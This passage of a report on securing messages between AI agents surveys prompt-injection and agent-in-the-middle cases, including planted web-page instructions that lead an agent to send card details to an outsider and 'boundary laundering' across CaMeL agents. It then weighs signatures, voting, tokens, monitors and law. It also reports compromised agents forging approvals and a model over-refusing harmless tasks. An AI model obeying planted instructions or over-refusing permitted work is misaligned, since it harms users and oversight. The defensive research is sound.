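The report names two specific flaws, both in MCP servers. One, in Google's MCP Toolbox, let an attacker make the server contact internal or outside addresses the attacker chose. Google rated its severity at 8 and fixed it in version 1.5.0. The other, in a data-export tool from the security company Rapid7, let an attacker insert data into a query and was rated only 2.7 for severity. Both are fairly conventional programming errors. They make it more plausible that an instruction could do damage once it reached a server, but they are not evidence that an instruction has travelled through several agents in a working system, and Antipov reports no victims.

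### How many cases involve an agent rewriting instructions?

None of the five main cases shows an intermediate agent changing a user's genuine instructions on their way to another agent.

| Case | Evidence | Relay | Who misused it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Harm to real users | A mail tool | Apparently its own maintainer | Koi's scanner noticed a change between versions |
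| Model routers | Measurement of live services | Nine routers that inserted code | Their operators, or somebody further along | Liu and colleagues tested them |
| AgentCore | Demonstration | An agent open to the public | Outsiders who took it over | Zenity tested the platform |
| ServiceNow | Demonstration | An agent that reads records | A user with few privileges, through planted text | AppOmni tested the product |
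| MCP and A2A | Demonstration | Agents that trust one another | An outsider, through planted text | Mohiuddin studied the protocols |

The ServiceNow and MCP/A2A work comes closest to showing an altered message, because an agent passes on an attacker's instruction as its own. But the agent adds a new instruction and doesn't change the user's original one. The mail tool copied messages, the routers inserted code, and Zenity's researchers used stolen credentials to reach the other agents.

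Criminals may have had easier options than deceiving a model. A router operator can read and change every reply directly, and stolen credentials work more reliably than text written to persuade a model. Many agent pipelines also have no network link to intercept.

But an agent that rewrote instructions would also be harder to catch. Koi could compare two versions of a public package, and Liu and colleagues could plant bait and see who took it, but the messages between a company's agents are usually private and may not be kept. A company that found a changed instruction might mistake it for the accidental damage seen in the laboratory chains. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none.

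## Which technical fixes still work when the relay is meant to rewrite the message?

A tower operator on the Chappe telegraph had to copy what he saw, so any change he made was a fault. An AI agent that summarises or plans has to change its input, so the recipient can't treat every change as tampering. The user's signature on the original request shows what the user wrote, but it doesn't cover a summary that another agent wrote later. DKIM2's record of edits helps little, because it would have to contain most of the original.

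In the Lisbon hotel booking, a request for a refundable room under 150 euros a night passed through an orchestrator, a reading agent, a summarising agent and an acting agent. Several things could go wrong on the way:

- A broker service that carries messages between the agents swaps the recommended hotel for another.
- The summarising agent leaves out the word "refundable".
- A web page contains a hidden instruction, and the acting agent obeys it by sending the user's card details to a stranger.
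- A web page falsely describes a room as refundable.

Signatures and duplicate routes suit relays like the broker, which should pass messages on unchanged. The other faults arise inside an agent or on a web page, so checking whether the text changed in transit will miss them.

### Generals who sign their orders

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) contains the classic result on signatures and dishonest relays. It describes generals trying to agree on a plan when some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and they tell one another what they received. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

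With three generals and unsigned messages, a single traitor can prevent this. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor and sends each lieutenant a different order, one attacks and the other retreats.

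Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, tolerating *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven.

If the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, they can tolerate any number of traitors. Each lieutenant adds his signature to the commander's signed order and passes it on, so he can no longer misreport what the commander wrote. If a commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", both versions reach every loyal lieutenant, which exposes him, and the loyal lieutenants all apply the same rule for conflicting orders. The method can take up to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *m* − 1) messages for *n* generals and *m* traitors, or 3,024 for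 ten generals and three traitors.

The proof depends on loyal generals being able to reach one another without going through a traitor. An agent pipeline is often a single line, so one dishonest relay can withhold a signed request, though it cannot alter it undetected. The lieutenants also copy the order word for word, whereas a summarising agent writes a new text and can sign it only in its own name. The method ensures that everyone works from the same input, but that input may still be false.

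Agents can still usefully sign what they write. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a message format for agents that each do part of a task and pass on the rest. Each message contains the result of the current step, the remaining work, the user's deadline, the agents the user allows, and a hash of the previous message. Each agent signs its own message, and the hashes link the messages into a chain so that changes to earlier steps can be detected.

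In the Lisbon booking, this would expose the broker, because it cannot produce the summarising agent's signature for a different hotel. It would not expose the omission of "refundable", because the summarising agent would have signed the incomplete summary. Like the payment orders from Bangladesh Bank, the summary would be authentic but not what the person in charge wanted.

### Five routes and a majority vote

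*MIRROR* avoids the need to manage keys by sending each message over several routes, such as different brokers or API gateways, and letting the receiver compare what arrives. With five routes it works like this:

1. The sending agent writes its message once, and its software puts the text into a fixed format.
2. The software computes a hash of the message, 32 bytes long.
3. Three routes carry the message and the hash, and the other two carry only the hash.
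4. The receiver looks for a hash that at least three of the five routes report, and accepts a message that matches it.

The hash involves no secret, so a corrupt route can alter the message and compute a matching hash. All the protection comes from the vote. An attacker who controls fewer than half of the routes cannot get a false message accepted, and cannot block the true one as long as the other routes work. An attacker who controls more than half can do both. A route that times out still counts towards the five routes, so two corrupt routes and one ordinary outage leave no majority, and the receiver rejects the message.

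Suppose each route is corrupt with probability 10 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. If all five routes run through one provider, which is corrupt with probability 10 per cent, the attacker has a majority 10 per cent of the time, and the extra routes have achieved nothing. *MIRROR* recommends that no provider should carry a majority of routes. Splitting five routes among three providers as two, two and one means that an attacker needs two of the providers, which at 10 per cent each happens about 2.8 per cent of the time. This only works if the providers really are separate, and two companies may resell the same infrastructure without their customers knowing.

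In tests with the AutoGen toolkit, an agent-in-the-middle attack succeeded on every programming task without a defence. With the five-route defence, it always failed when one or two routes were corrupt and always succeeded when three or more were. This pattern follows from the arithmetic, so the tests mainly show that the software works as designed. All the routes shared one backend, so the tests don't show whether real providers fail independently.

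The researchers also tried a language model as a judge to check messages for tampering. It reduced the attack success rate to almost zero in AutoGen and CAMEL, another toolkit. But in CAMEL it also blocked between 10.2 and 44.2 per cent of harmless outputs, depending on the task. In MetaGPT, the imitation software company, the judge stopped only some attacks and multiplied token use by 35. MIRROR made no extra calls to a model, but it used more bandwidth, and the researchers did not measure the delay.

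MIRROR assumes that the endpoints are honest. A compromised summarising agent would send the same false recommendation over all five routes, and the vote would accept it unanimously, whereas a judge might notice that the agent had sent something suspicious. The MIRROR paper says that signatures are the better choice wherever the keys are already available, because a signature exposes tampering even on a single route.

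Majority voting is hard to apply to summaries written by several agents. Lamport and colleagues point out that voting between computers assumes all working machines produce the same output from the same input, and two honest agents will rarely write identical summaries. The agents could instead fill in the same form (hotel, price, refundable or not) and vote on each entry. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and agents that read the same false web page would agree on the false answer.

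### Sending the user's own words along

An agent that acts on a summary alone cannot tell what the summary left out, just as readers of the Ems telegram could not tell what Bismarck had cut. The pipeline could pass on the user's signed request, unchanged, along with the summary, so that the agent can compare the two.

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a version for purchases. The user signs a structured mandate in advance, and the agent attaches it as proof of authorisation when it tries to pay. A mandate for the hotel might specify a single refundable booking in Lisbon, with two dates and a limit of 150 euros a night. An ordinary program at the booking system then compares the mandate with the reservation the agent is about to make. If the summarising agent left out "refundable", the program would still refuse a non-refundable room. This end-to-end check tests the user's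 conditions rather than the wording of the message.

A signed mandate works only for conditions that a program can test, such as price and cancellation terms, and not for "quiet" or "a nice neighbourhood". Somebody also has to turn the user's informal request into a mandate. If a language model does that, it may omit a condition at that stage, so the user has to read the mandate before signing it.

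An attacker can also satisfy the conditions. A compromised summarising agent could recommend an accomplice's hotel at 149 euros with free cancellation, and every check would pass. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this problem the "intent gap". A signed token proves that a key delegated authority, but not that the person intended the action at the end of the chain. The gap is widest in long chains, where the person approves only a general goal. *AI Identity* (2026) lists verifying intent among five problems that no current technology solves, and questions whether cryptography can ever prove intent.

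Some designers try to narrow the gap by checking every hand-off. *SentinelAgent* (2026) places a separate service between agents. The service compares each delegated task with the original intent, limits which tools the next agent may call and checks the type of output that agent returns. The paper describes the service as immune to prompt injection because it does not process language as instructions. That claim is slightly too strong. One component judges how the meanings of two texts relate, and even though it cannot follow instructions, an attacker may be able to find wording that it misjudges.

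### Permissions that can only shrink

A request can also limit what later agents can do, but ordinary access tokens are poor at this. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), a user's token lists everything the user may open, so an agent that needs only project files also gets access to personnel records. An agent can exchange the token for a narrower one using OAuth, the standard system for granting apps limited access, but this requires contacting a server at every hand-off. *AIP* (2026) points out that the new token also has no record of the original chain of authorisation.

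Several recent designs use tokens that an agent can narrow by itself but cannot widen. One type, the macaroon, relies on a function called HMAC, which computes a code from a secret and a piece of text. An access service with the secret *K* might start a token for the hotel, and each agent could add a condition:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "hotel booking 123")

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "Lisbon only")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "at most 150 euros a night")

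The next agent receives the list of conditions and *s*₂. It can add a condition by computing *s*₃ from *s*₂, but it cannot remove the price limit, because that would require *s*₁, and nobody can reverse HMAC to get *s*₁ from *s*₂. The service that knows *K* recomputes the chain and compares the result with the value it received. A related type of token, the biscuit, uses public keys, so a recipient can check it without knowing a secret.

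The designs differ in what they check besides the limits themselves. *AGENTCAP* (2026) verifies every hand-off back to the start each time an agent uses a token, in case somebody has since revoked one. *Mandato* (2026) extends the rule to human oversight. If the user wants to confirm each payment, no agent further down the chain can make payments automatic.

Safin and colleagues tested whether permission checks still work when an agent is compromised. They replaced the Validator in their four-agent chain with a routine that forged approvals. Without further checks, every unsafe task went ahead. They then required the Executor to verify a signed, single-use token and to consult a separate policy on which actions were allowed. The Validator still approved everything, but no unsafe action reached the database.

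When the attacker also held the signing key, the policy stopped every attack even without the token, while the token alone stopped none. In most of the tests, the policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to grade the results, which made success almost automatic. They therefore repeated the attack using a policy written by hand without the labels, and that policy worked equally well. Because the same group wrote both the policy and the 60 test tasks, the results show that a program can enforce a good policy, but they don't show how hard it is to write one for a real company.

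They also planted a forged approval in a document. This did not lead the Validator to approve unsafe tasks, but it made the Validator so cautious that it refused 49 per cent of the safe ones. Adding an agent that removed such claims before the Validator read them cut refusals of safe tasks to 7 per cent. The Validator then approved about one unsafe task in 24, but the Executor's checks blocked those. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so subtler ones might get past the extra agent, but not past the policy, which does not take the documents as input.

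Narrow permissions limit the damage in the Lisbon booking. An acting agent that can only book hotels cannot send card details to a stranger, whatever instructions it reads on a web page. But somebody has to choose those limits. If the orchestrator gives every agent its full powers, as AgentCore's default settings more or less did, every token in the chain will be valid even when an agent acts outside its task.

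### Recording who wrote what

A provenance record for the hotel recommendation would show which web page each fact came from and which agent wrote each version of the text. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes how to make such records hard to forge. The software that runs an agent hashes and signs each output, so the model never has to handle the key.

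The paper also considers what happens when somebody steals an agent's key. In a simple chain, only the agent receiving a task records who gave it, so a thief with that agent's key can name any company as the source. The paper therefore proposes that the agent handing over the task also sign the link. Of the three designs it compares, only this one rejected a false claim about the source after the theft.

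The records mainly help after an incident, much as Western Union's office copies showed where "bay" had become "buy". Investigators could find the agent that dropped "refundable" and revoke its access, but only if someone had kept the texts, because a hash can only confirm that a stored copy is unchanged. A signature cannot show that an output was harmless or prevent the booking.

To prevent harm, the acting agent would need to treat text from a web page differently from the user's request. That is difficult once a model has blended the two into one summary.

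### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits an agent's work between two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a short program for the whole task. The quarantined model reads web pages and e-mails but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a step that breaks a security policy.

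For the hotel, the program might search for rooms, ask the quarantined model to extract the price and cancellation terms from each page, choose the cheapest suitable room, and book it. A hidden instruction on one of the pages cannot add a step that sends the card details somewhere, because the planning model wrote the whole program before any page was opened. The page can still influence the values in the program, so a page that falsely describes a room as refundable may well get it booked. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes controlling which actions run, which the design prevents, from manipulating the data those actions use, which the split between models does not prevent by itself.

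In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether the protection still works when several agents, each running CaMeL, work together. They told an orchestrator to send a summary of some job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the orchestrator had the quarantined model summarise them. Neither agent changed its plan. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its request to a notification agent, whose planning model read the whole text as an instruction from its user. The notification agent messaged Julie and also e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

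The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to the next. They also prove that if users can ask for any ordinary combination of tools, every system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source has a weakness of this kind, even if each agent is secure on its own.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each hand-off two channels. The orchestrator might write "book the hotel named in the attached field" in one and put the hotel's name in the other. The next agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of it. The table shows the results on a set of office, banking and travel tasks, with 949 attacks on each model.

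| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
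| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |

On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL, which adds a second channel.

Models complete fewer tasks with the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 20.6 points. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance, GPT-5.5's rate fell by 8.0 points and Fable 5's by 20.5. Fable 5's scores in the table are hard to interpret because it refused many tasks that contained no attack. On the 45 of the 97 tasks that it did not refuse, its completion rate fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent.

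Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If every suitable hotel in Lisbon were full, an ordinary agent could try something else, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program already allowed for it. In the maintenance tasks, some agents that could not find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. A hotel search could similarly return prices for the following week.

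Both the zero in the multi-CaMeL column and GPT-5.5's zero without any defence come from a fixed set of attacks. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result does not show immunity, since adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model tested in a large public competition. Multi-CaMeL should resist adaptive attackers better than a model's own judgement, because it does not depend on recognising an attack. Its known gaps are that untrusted data can still influence which branch of the planning model's program runs, and that the interpreter can lose track of a value's origin when a change to that value depends on an untrusted condition.

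The next table applies the fixes described so far to the Lisbon booking.

| Fix | The broker swaps the hotel | The summary omits "refundable" | A web page plants an instruction to send card details | A web page lies about refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent signs its messages | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Five routes and a vote | Caught if three routes are honest | Missed | Missed | Missed |
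| A program checks the booking against the signed request | Caught if the new hotel breaks a condition | Caught | Missed | Caught if the booking system has the true terms |
| Permission only to book hotels in Lisbon under 150 euros | Caught if the new hotel is outside the limits | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Provenance record | Traceable afterwards | Traceable afterwards | Traceable afterwards | Traceable afterwards |
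| Separate channels for instructions and data | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |

### Four defences against fourteen attacks

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* measured how much several such defences achieve separately and together. The researchers built a chain of six agents for analysing company filings and attacked it in 14 ways, with 50 versions of each attack. The attacker could plant text in the user's input, documents, database records and replies from outside services, but did not control any agent. The defences were:

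- signatures and provenance records on messages between agents;
- a filter at each agent's boundary, which checked the format and length of messages and looked for instructions in them;
- tool permissions limited to each agent's role;
- a monitor that looked for unusual patterns in who was sending what to whom.

The table gives attack success rates. The last column averages the four categories, weighted by the number of attacks in each.

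| Defence | User input | Documents and tools | Messages between agents | Misleading the orchestrator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signatures and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filter | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Limited permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
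| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

No single defence cut the average by half, because each mostly stopped one kind of attack. Signatures did nothing about a poisoned document, and the filter did nothing about messages between agents. The paper gives the combined rate as 4.2 per cent, although its own category figures imply 3.2, and the reduction is large either way.

The drop from 31 to 2.8 per cent with signatures is surprising. The paper explains that planted instructions cannot forge a signature, but an agent that has accepted a planted instruction will still sign its next message. The improvement may have come from the provenance records, or from test messages that already lacked a valid signature. Limited permissions stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but they look weak in the table because its rates cover every kind of misbehaviour.

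The defences add little delay. Signing took 3 milliseconds per message and filtering took 12, which together added 225 milliseconds, or 4.7 per cent, to a 15-message task. The filter's false alarms may matter more. It wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless content, and if that rate applies independently to each message, about 30 per cent of honest 15-message tasks would lose at least one message.

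The test used three models from 2024, and the researchers reported the highest success rate among them for each attack, so the starting figures are a poor guide to newer systems. The attacks were also fixed in advance. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* cites a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted to the leading defences succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Adaptation should help most against the filter, because the filter has to recognise an attack. Rewording a request does not help an attacker if the agent has no permission to use the requested tool.

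### Can a model sense a bad message?

Another approach measures a model's internal activity as it processes a message. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. A model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in units called heads. The team found that different heads respond to messages that are false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. Their tool, A-Trust, averages the attention each head of a small Llama model gives to a message, then uses a simple statistical formula to estimate the probability of each fault. If any estimate passes its threshold, the system discards the message.

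A-Trust caught between 77 and 90 per cent of malicious messages, depending on the attack, task and layout. A language model asked to rate the messages caught 50 to 68 per cent. In chains of four agents, an agent-in-the-middle attack meant to make the system refuse its task succeeded 83 to 94 per cent of the time without A-Trust and 14 to 21 per cent with it. A check with A-Trust took 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 11.71 seconds for the language model.

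It also discarded 7 to 10 per cent of messages in conversations with no attacker. If the rate were 8 per cent and the errors were independent, an honest exchange of ten messages would have a 57 per cent chance of losing at least one. Factual claims were the hardest to judge. With a single threshold, A-Trust wrongly flagged a third of the messages that had no factual fault, so the researchers sent doubtful cases to another model with access to Google Search.

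A rule added by He and colleagues removes an agent when more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 questions look untrustworthy. In their tests, it identified every malicious agent and no honest ones, but those malicious agents misbehaved consistently. An agent that altered one message in five would stay in the system, and the attacking model MAST had already learned to leave some messages alone.

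The team did not test attackers who know about A-Trust, arguing that they would need access to the trust scores, which are internal to the system. But the Llama model is freely available and the researchers released their code and training data, so an attacker could build a copy and practise on it. A well-written summary that omits "refundable" might go undetected even without such practice, since none of the six faults is an omission.

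### Older fixes and their agent counterparts

| Older fix | Agent counterpart | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A digital signature on a message | Each agent signs what it writes | A mistaken or compromised agent signs a bad summary |
| Repeating a telegram to compare the two copies | Several routes and a majority vote | Routes may share a provider, and the sender may be compromised |
| Comparing an edited dispatch with the original | The user's signed request travels beside the summary | Programs cannot check vague wishes, and an attacker can stay within the conditions |
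| A test key computed from the amount and a shared secret | A permission token that later agents can only narrow | Somebody has to set tight limits at the start |
| Office copies of telegrams | Signed provenance records | They help after the damage, and only if someone keeps the texts |
| Tower operators who pass on signals without the codebook | A planning model that never reads outside data | False facts still get through, and agents complete fewer tasks |
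| Inspectors who look for suspicious traffic | Filters, monitors and trust scores | They block honest messages, and attackers can learn to avoid them |

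## Which rules and institutions carry over to AI agents?

Signatures, narrow permissions and provenance records only help if somebody sets them up, maintains them and is held responsible when something goes wrong. Telegraph companies and banks used laws, contracts, auditors and approval rules to ensure this, and most of these measures worked because a person had something to lose. An AI agent has no wages or liberty to lose, so penalties have to fall on the people responsible for it.

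In the Lisbon hotel booking, those could be:

- the model provider, which trains and runs the language model;
- the framework author, who writes the software that passes messages between agents;
- the tool maintainer, who supplies an add-on such as a mail program;
- the router operator, who forwards requests to the model;
- the deploying company, which assembles the parts and sells the booking service.

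A large model provider has assets and an address that a court can find, while the operator of a free router may have neither. Eight of the nine routers that Liu and colleagues caught inserting code were free.

### Criminal penalties

The telegraph laws applied to named clerks at fixed posts, so an investigator who found the right station had a short list of suspects. Even then, a fine was a weak deterrent, and the prospect of prison probably mattered more. Guibout's bribes came to roughly 7,500 francs and the maximum fine under the law of 1837 was 10,000, so the expected fine would have exceeded the bribes only if he thought conviction was more than 75 per cent likely.

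The main computer-misuse law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It punishes anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or systems, and practically every computer on the internet counts as protected. A router operator who inserts malicious code into a customer's replies fits this description well.

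It is harder to prosecute a relay operator for misusing messages it is allowed to read. The Act also covers people who obtain information by exceeding their authorised access. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his access, because his job entitled him to use the database. A router's customers likewise give it access to their messages. Prosecutors could still charge an operator who used a customer's password to enter another system, and fraud law may apply to a reseller who charges for one model and supplies another.

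Criminal liability depends on what a person knew or intended. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page can be guilty even though an agent carries it out. If the summarising agent drops the word "refundable" by mistake, nobody has committed a crime.

Police also have to find the offender. The maintainer of postmark-mcp, the mail tool that sent hidden copies, worked under his real name, which gives police a lead. A router operator can sell to customers abroad, or close the business and reopen under another name. The operator may also be passing on changes made by a second router.

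### Liability for altered messages

Primrose knew whom to sue. Western Union ran the line, kept the office copies and had the money to pay him, although its printed terms protected it. An agent pipeline can split the operation of the relay, the records and the money for damages among five parties, each of which can blame the others.

The European Union's AI Act deals with part of this problem for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A recruiter who adapts a general-purpose AI system to score CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the full set of duties. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

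The recruiter also needs a written agreement with each supplier, setting out the information, technical access and other help the recruiter needs to comply. According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the European think tank CERRE, this requirement applies to any third party that supplies tools, services or components, including models.

| Party | Position under Article 25 in a high-risk system | What a customer who loses money can usually recover |
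|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Written agreement, even if the general-purpose model is open-source | Fees, up to a limit in the contract |
| Framework author | Written agreement, unless the software is free and open-source | Nothing, if the software was free |
| Tool maintainer | Written agreement, unless the tool is free and open-source | Nothing, if the tool was free |
| Router operator | Written agreement | Fees at best, if the customer can find the operator |
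| Deploying company | Provider's full duties if it adapts a general system to a high-risk use | Whatever its contract and consumer law allow |

The open-source exemption is reasonable for volunteers, but it leaves a gap because agents install many of their tools from free public libraries. Article 25 also requires only that information be shared, and does not specify who pays when a router changes an applicant's score. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but companies don't have to use them. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to make breaches punishable, but Article 25 sets no penalty. Hotel booking is not a high-risk use, so none of these duties would apply to booking the room in Lisbon.

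Product liability goes further for physical harm. According to Agent Liability EU, a website on AI and liability law, the revised Product Liability Directive lets a victim recover from any party that contributed to the damage. A patient injured because an agent altered a dosage would not have to work out each company's share before suing. The directive treats software as a product, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and bars companies from using contracts to avoid liability to the victim. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as Primrose's.

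Who bears financial losses therefore depends largely on contracts, whose terms resemble those printed on the back of telegraph forms. Western Union limited its liability to the price of an ordinary telegram, or fifty times the price of a repeated one. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users limit its liability to the previous twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Resellers often set similar limits. A customer who paid a reseller $20 a month on those terms could recover at most $240, even if an altered reply destroyed a year's work. Free software is commonly released under the MIT licence, under which its developers accept no liability.

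Two of the Supreme Court's reasons for siding with Western Union are weaker for routers. The company had offered more protection for a higher price, whereas a router's customers can rarely pay extra to be able to check a reply against the model's original. The court also said an operator could not judge what a coded message was worth, but a router handles unencrypted text and could at least identify commands that delete files or move money. Courts still commonly enforce liability limits between businesses, though usually not for deliberate fraud, much as the older telegraph judgments held.

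### Audits

Auditors caught telegraph and bank frauds when they knew who had handled the message and had a record that the suspect could not edit. With AI agents, it is often unclear who handled the message, because people lend agents their own logins. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern. If an agent logs in as Alice and pays the wrong hotel, the log shows that Alice made the payment. NIST advises giving every agent its own credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

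South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) recommend the same in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. They add that an agent may act for a user at one moment and on its own the next, so an auditor needs to know which it was doing.

CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from an industry coalition, proposes short-lived identities tied to a signature of the agent's current code and model. Other systems would check the identity whenever the agent did something critical. This check would expose a tampered program but not a planted instruction, because an agent that obeys one is still running the approved code and model. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners includes a similar case, in which a compromised agent approves payments while its audit log entries look legitimate.

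Some auditors would like agents to record their intentions as well as their actions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to make such records tamper-proof. A signature can protect a record from later changes, but it doesn't make the agent's explanation true. The booking site's records are better evidence, just as the New York Fed's were for Bangladesh Bank.

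Audits would also have to be more frequent than Swift's yearly declarations. The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp worked properly, so auditing any of them would not have revealed the problem in the sixteenth. The deploying company needs to repeat its checks whenever a supplier changes the model, tool or framework.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including securing the monitors, keeping evidence and notifying the government. (US agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean AI since an executive order in September.) The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" to exclude anything an attacker directed the agent to do, so the definition would not cover an agent obeying a planted instruction. The same monitoring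 and evidence would still help investigators in such a case.

### Separation of duties

Requiring two bank employees to approve a payment works if they have separate logins and judge the payment independently, because a thief then has to deceive or bribe both. Two copies of one model can have separate logins, but their weaknesses are the same.

A person is a more independent checker, but only while paying attention. NIST compares constant requests for approval to an attack in which thieves bombard someone with login prompts until they tap "allow". Users who are asked too often learn to click without reading, so the log shows human approval for actions that nobody considered.

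Asking the user can also create a risk. MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation that asks the user for more information in the middle of a task. NIST warns that elicitation could collect a user's password, and the agent could then pose as the user. MCP's rules warn against requesting sensitive information this way.

It is better to split the work between different kinds of checker. For example, an agent proposes a booking, an ordinary program enforces the price limit, and a person uses a separate device to approve only the few payments above a certain amount. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which the user reviews the intended actions in advance and is interrupted less often.

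Surace, a commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, wants every agent to have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access. This would make one person answerable for permissions that might otherwise stay at a supplier's defaults, though the owner would not check each booking.

### Removing the relay

Strowger's automatic exchange took away the telephone operator's choice of where to connect a call. An AI agent that replaces a clerk can still alter a message, because it interprets what it receives and can write something else.

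The closer equivalent is to take agents out of steps that need no interpretation. A form could send the dates, price limit and cancellation terms straight from the user to the booking system, so that no agent could drop the word "refundable" when summarizing the request. The agents would still search and recommend. This works poorly for open-ended requests, such as planning a holiday around a friend's wedding. It also shifts trust to whoever builds the form and the booking system.

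### What do the standards require?

MCP and A2A (the protocol that connects agents to one another) contain requirements, but these bind only developers who claim to follow them. In the November 2025 version of MCP, authorisation is optional and, as Booth and colleagues explain, relies on OAuth. A server that uses authorisation must check that an access token was issued for that server, and must not forward the token to another service. This stops a relay from reusing a user's token further down the chain.

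Under A2A, each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and the login methods it accepts. Since version 0.3, released in July 2025, publishers may sign their cards. The signature shows who published the card but not who wrote a later message. An agent's server must authenticate every request, but the login covers only one connection. The third agent in a chain therefore learns which agent called it but has no standard proof of what the user asked for.

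OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. Its seventh entry, ASI07, is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as unauthenticated or unprotected messages that allow spoofing. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, a vendor's guide, lists the defences:

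- both agents prove their identity before they communicate;
- the sender signs each message;
- each message includes a number that the recipient accepts only once, to prevent replay;
- the agents fix the protocol version in advance;
- registries list only agents with signed cards.

These are recommendations, and they work mainly against forged or altered messages. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) call the ten risks "not theoretical" in the launch post for *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They name an incident for six of the risks, but not for ASI07. This fits the lack of known cases of anyone altering messages between deployed agents.

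NIST has so far mostly asked questions rather than set rules. In February it published a paper asking how an agent can prove its authority and how to handle delegation. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counted over 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still being planned in November and will at first exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. That makes the project manageable but leaves out dealings between strangers' agents, where identity is hardest to establish.

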